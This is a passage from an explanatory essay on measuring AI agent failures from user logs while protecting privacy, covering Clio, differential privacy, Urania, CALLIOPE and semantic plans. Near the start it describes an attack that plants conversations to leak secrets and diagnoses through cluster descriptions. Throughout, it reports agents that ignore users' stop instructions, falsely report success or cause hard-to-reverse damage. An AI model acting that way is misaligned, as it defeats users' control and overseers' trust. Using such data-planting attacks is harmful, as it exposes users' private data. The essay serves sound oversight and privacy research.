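Coding logs are vulnerable too. In a separate test on the Claude copy, the attack recovered the secret access key from 56 of 100 artificial programming requests. Each request included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it easier to extract.

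The researchers gave the model that runs Clio's final audit 163 cluster descriptions from which they had already extracted a diagnosis, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top privacy score, on the grounds that ages, genders and common illnesses don't name anyone. But someone who already knows a person's age, gender and symptoms can still recognise that person in the description.

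Annamalai and colleagues attacked copies of Anthropic's system rather than the live one. In the live system, the planted conversations would first have to be sampled from a huge number of others. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic also had staff review every cluster by hand before sharing the results. Outside auditors failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider that a visiting researcher, or someone who knows one, could use knowledge of how a study works to plant conversations that exploit it.

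Anthropic told them it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access. They doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

A study that only counts corrections can protect users more simply, by publishing the yes-or-no totals and leaving out the written descriptions. A total can't contain an access key. (A word search like Claude Code's count of swear words needs even less information, but it detects corrections poorly.) Totals can still expose someone. Suppose a company reports that three users had to repeat a stop instruction, then removes one person's data at their request and changes the figure to two. Anyone who knows who made the request can tell that this person was one of the three.

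### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what such comparisons can reveal. The publisher adds random noise to the result, so that any given result would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of logs that differ only in one person's data, *M* the procedure that produces the published result, and *E* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

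Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) controls how much the probabilities can differ, and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely. The limit rises to 2.72 times at ε = 1 and to about 72 billion times at ε = 25, which is hardly a limit. The other number, δ (delta), is an allowance for results that break this limit, often around one in a million.

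For a simple count, the publisher can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes larger errors less likely. If one person can change the count by at most 1, the noise must have a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is then √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, however large the count is.

| True number of users who repeated a stop instruction | Range of the published figure, 95% of the time | Standard deviation as a share of the count |
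|---|---|---|
| 800 | 797 to 803 | 0.2% |
| 11 | 8 to 14 | 13% |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 47% |

The noise barely affects a count of 800 repeated stops and is much smaller than the likely errors of an LLM judge. If the judge's precision were 90%, 80 of the 800 would be false alarms. But with a count of three, the noise could easily double the published figure or reduce it to zero without any change in the agent.

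These ranges hold only if each person adds at most one to the count. If one user could contribute as many as 20 repeated stops, the noise would need a scale of 20, with a standard deviation of about 28. The publisher can avoid this extra noise by counting users who had to repeat themselves at least once, but then someone who did so three times counts the same as someone who did so once.

Publishing the figure more often also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so publishing a weekly count at ε = 1 would bring the total ε to 52 over a year for a person who could appear every week. To keep the year's total at 1, the weekly noise would need a standard deviation of about 74, or 9% of a weekly count of 800.

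### Private summaries with a guarantee

Researchers can count only the categories they have thought of. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds differential privacy to a simplified version of Clio to find unexpected categories while keeping a formal privacy guarantee.

Urania adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters, and again to each cluster's size before discarding the small ones. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. A model writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation or summary of one. A planted conversation can therefore change a few keyword totals but can't insert its own text into the description.

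The cost is that many topics disappear. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from the version without privacy.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The cluster sizes and the keyword list each add 1 to ε, so the total in the last row is about 5. At that level, one conversation can still make a result almost 150 times as likely. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation first, but they couldn't tell from their tests which kinds. If it leaves out unusual failures first, the summaries would be least useful for finding misalignment.

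A model comparing individual summaries chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of coverage, because a summary can describe one common topic well while rarer topics are missing. Noise can also make an empty cluster seem large enough to keep. Urania then gives it random keywords, so a published theme might describe no conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with far weaker privacy settings. With Claude models, 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were right at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack, so this isn't an independent comparison. The results still show that the noise helps, and that a formally private system can leak a great deal if ε is large.

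Urania's guarantee protects one conversation at a time. Someone with 50 conversations in the data has much weaker protection, because all 50 might mention the same client or illness.

#### CALLIOPE

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids the clustering step that caused many of Urania's losses. A model writes a summary and keywords for each document. The system adds noise to the keyword totals and drops rare keywords, and a model proposes topics from the rest. A model then assigns each document to a topic, and the system can publish a noisy count of the documents in each topic. It can repeat the process within a topic to find narrower ones.

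With more noise, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model generates topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues consider this a strength because the topics still make sense. For a study of misalignment, it is also a risk, since a model could generate a plausible topic such as "agent ignores user's limits" without any evidence of it in the logs. Readers would need to check the topic's noisy size as well as its name.

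In tests on six public collections, including banking questions, film reviews and news articles, a judge could match documents to the right topic more easily with CALLIOPE's descriptions than with Urania's, even though Urania had twice the total ε. The two were about equal on a test of whether documents in the same group belonged together. CALLIOPE cost about $175 on the largest collection, compared with $40 for Urania. None of the collections were chatbot logs. Like Urania, the tested version of CALLIOPE protects single documents, not everything from one person.

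#### Semantic plans

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes the most suitable design for tracking corrections over time. Before looking at the private data, the analyst fixes a list of concepts, which might include "repeated prohibition", "false report of success" and "change of mind". For each record, a program distributes at most one point among the concepts that apply. It then totals the points for each concept and adds noise to the totals. A language model writes a report from the noisy totals, and a separate checker rejects statements that the totals don't support.

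Because the concepts don't change, the analyst can compare one month with the next. Urania and Clio form new clusters each time, so a cluster from May may have no counterpart in June. Razeghi's system can also protect whole users by adding up each person's points and scaling the total down if it exceeds a fixed limit.

However, the totals aren't ordinary counts. A session with both a repeated prohibition and a false report might give half a point to each, so the total for repeated prohibitions could fall as false reports became more common, even if the number of broken prohibitions stayed the same. The limit on each user's points also reduces the influence of the people who have the most trouble. An analyst who wants the number of affected users would do better to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each concept and divide the ε among the questions.

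A fixed list of concepts can't reveal kinds of failure that aren't on it. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, so its performance on coding sessions is unknown.

### Rare cases and minimum sizes

Minimum cluster sizes can hide the cases a safety researcher wants to see. Tamkin and colleagues don't give Clio's minimum, but Annamalai and colleagues use a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 coding sessions. Even if all 11 ended up in one cluster, a minimum of 50 would remove the cluster.

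Conversations involving severe damage might instead end up in a larger cluster. If 11 of the 400 conversations in a cluster about database work involved severe damage, the model that writes the cluster's description would see one or two of them among the 50 it reads. Its description of the common theme would probably leave them out.

A larger sample helps only if the cases are similar. At the rate Tang and colleagues found, 250,000 sessions would contain about 134 such episodes, enough to pass a minimum of 50. But the 11 episodes had little in common, and a system that groups conversations by subject could easily put them in different groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

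A private count handles this better if researchers have defined "hard-to-reverse damage" in advance. At ε = 1, the published figure for 11 affected users would usually be between 8 and 14. That is accurate enough to show severe damage occurs, but it doesn't show what the agents did or how to prevent the damage.

### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor can learn different things from published totals and from the conversations themselves.

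| Question | With totals and the analysis code | By reading sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company use the same definition and judge each month? | Yes | Only by comparing many labels |
| Did it add the promised noise? | Yes | No |
| Are the flagged sessions real repeated prohibitions? | No | Yes |
| Does the judge miss many cases? | Partly, with artificial sessions | Yes, but this takes a lot of reading |
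| Did the agent receive the instruction, and could it have complied? | No | Often, if the log records enough |

Artificial sessions let an auditor test the judge without seeing private data. The auditor could write 100 sessions that each contain a repeated prohibition, and the company could add them to the logs under separate accounts and run the count again. If the total rises by about 80, the judge found roughly 80% of the artificial cases. With ε = 1 for each count, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of only about 2. The test might overestimate the share of real cases the judge finds, because invented sessions are often clearer than real ones.

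Reading real sessions gives better evidence about false alarms. Suppose the judge flags 800 of 100,000 sessions, and the auditor reads a random 200 of those. If 170 contain a real repeated prohibition, the judge's precision is about 85%, plus or minus about 4 points, so around 680 of the 800 flagged sessions contain one. Missed cases are much harder to find this way. If the judge missed 200, the auditor would have to read about 500 unflagged sessions, on average, to find one.

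Companies already read some conversations for safety reasons. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final audit when using it for safety investigations. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way. The accounts were using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

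An outside auditor would need similar access to investigate severe failures. Anthropic tells users that its analysis of general usage patterns gives employees no access to raw conversations, so it couldn't hand these logs to an auditor as part of that work. It could ask users for permission case by case. Someone who has just typed "STOP" three times might agree to share the session, especially if they could remove clients' names first. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so an auditor could use their sessions to help explain why agents ignore instructions, but not to estimate how often it happens.
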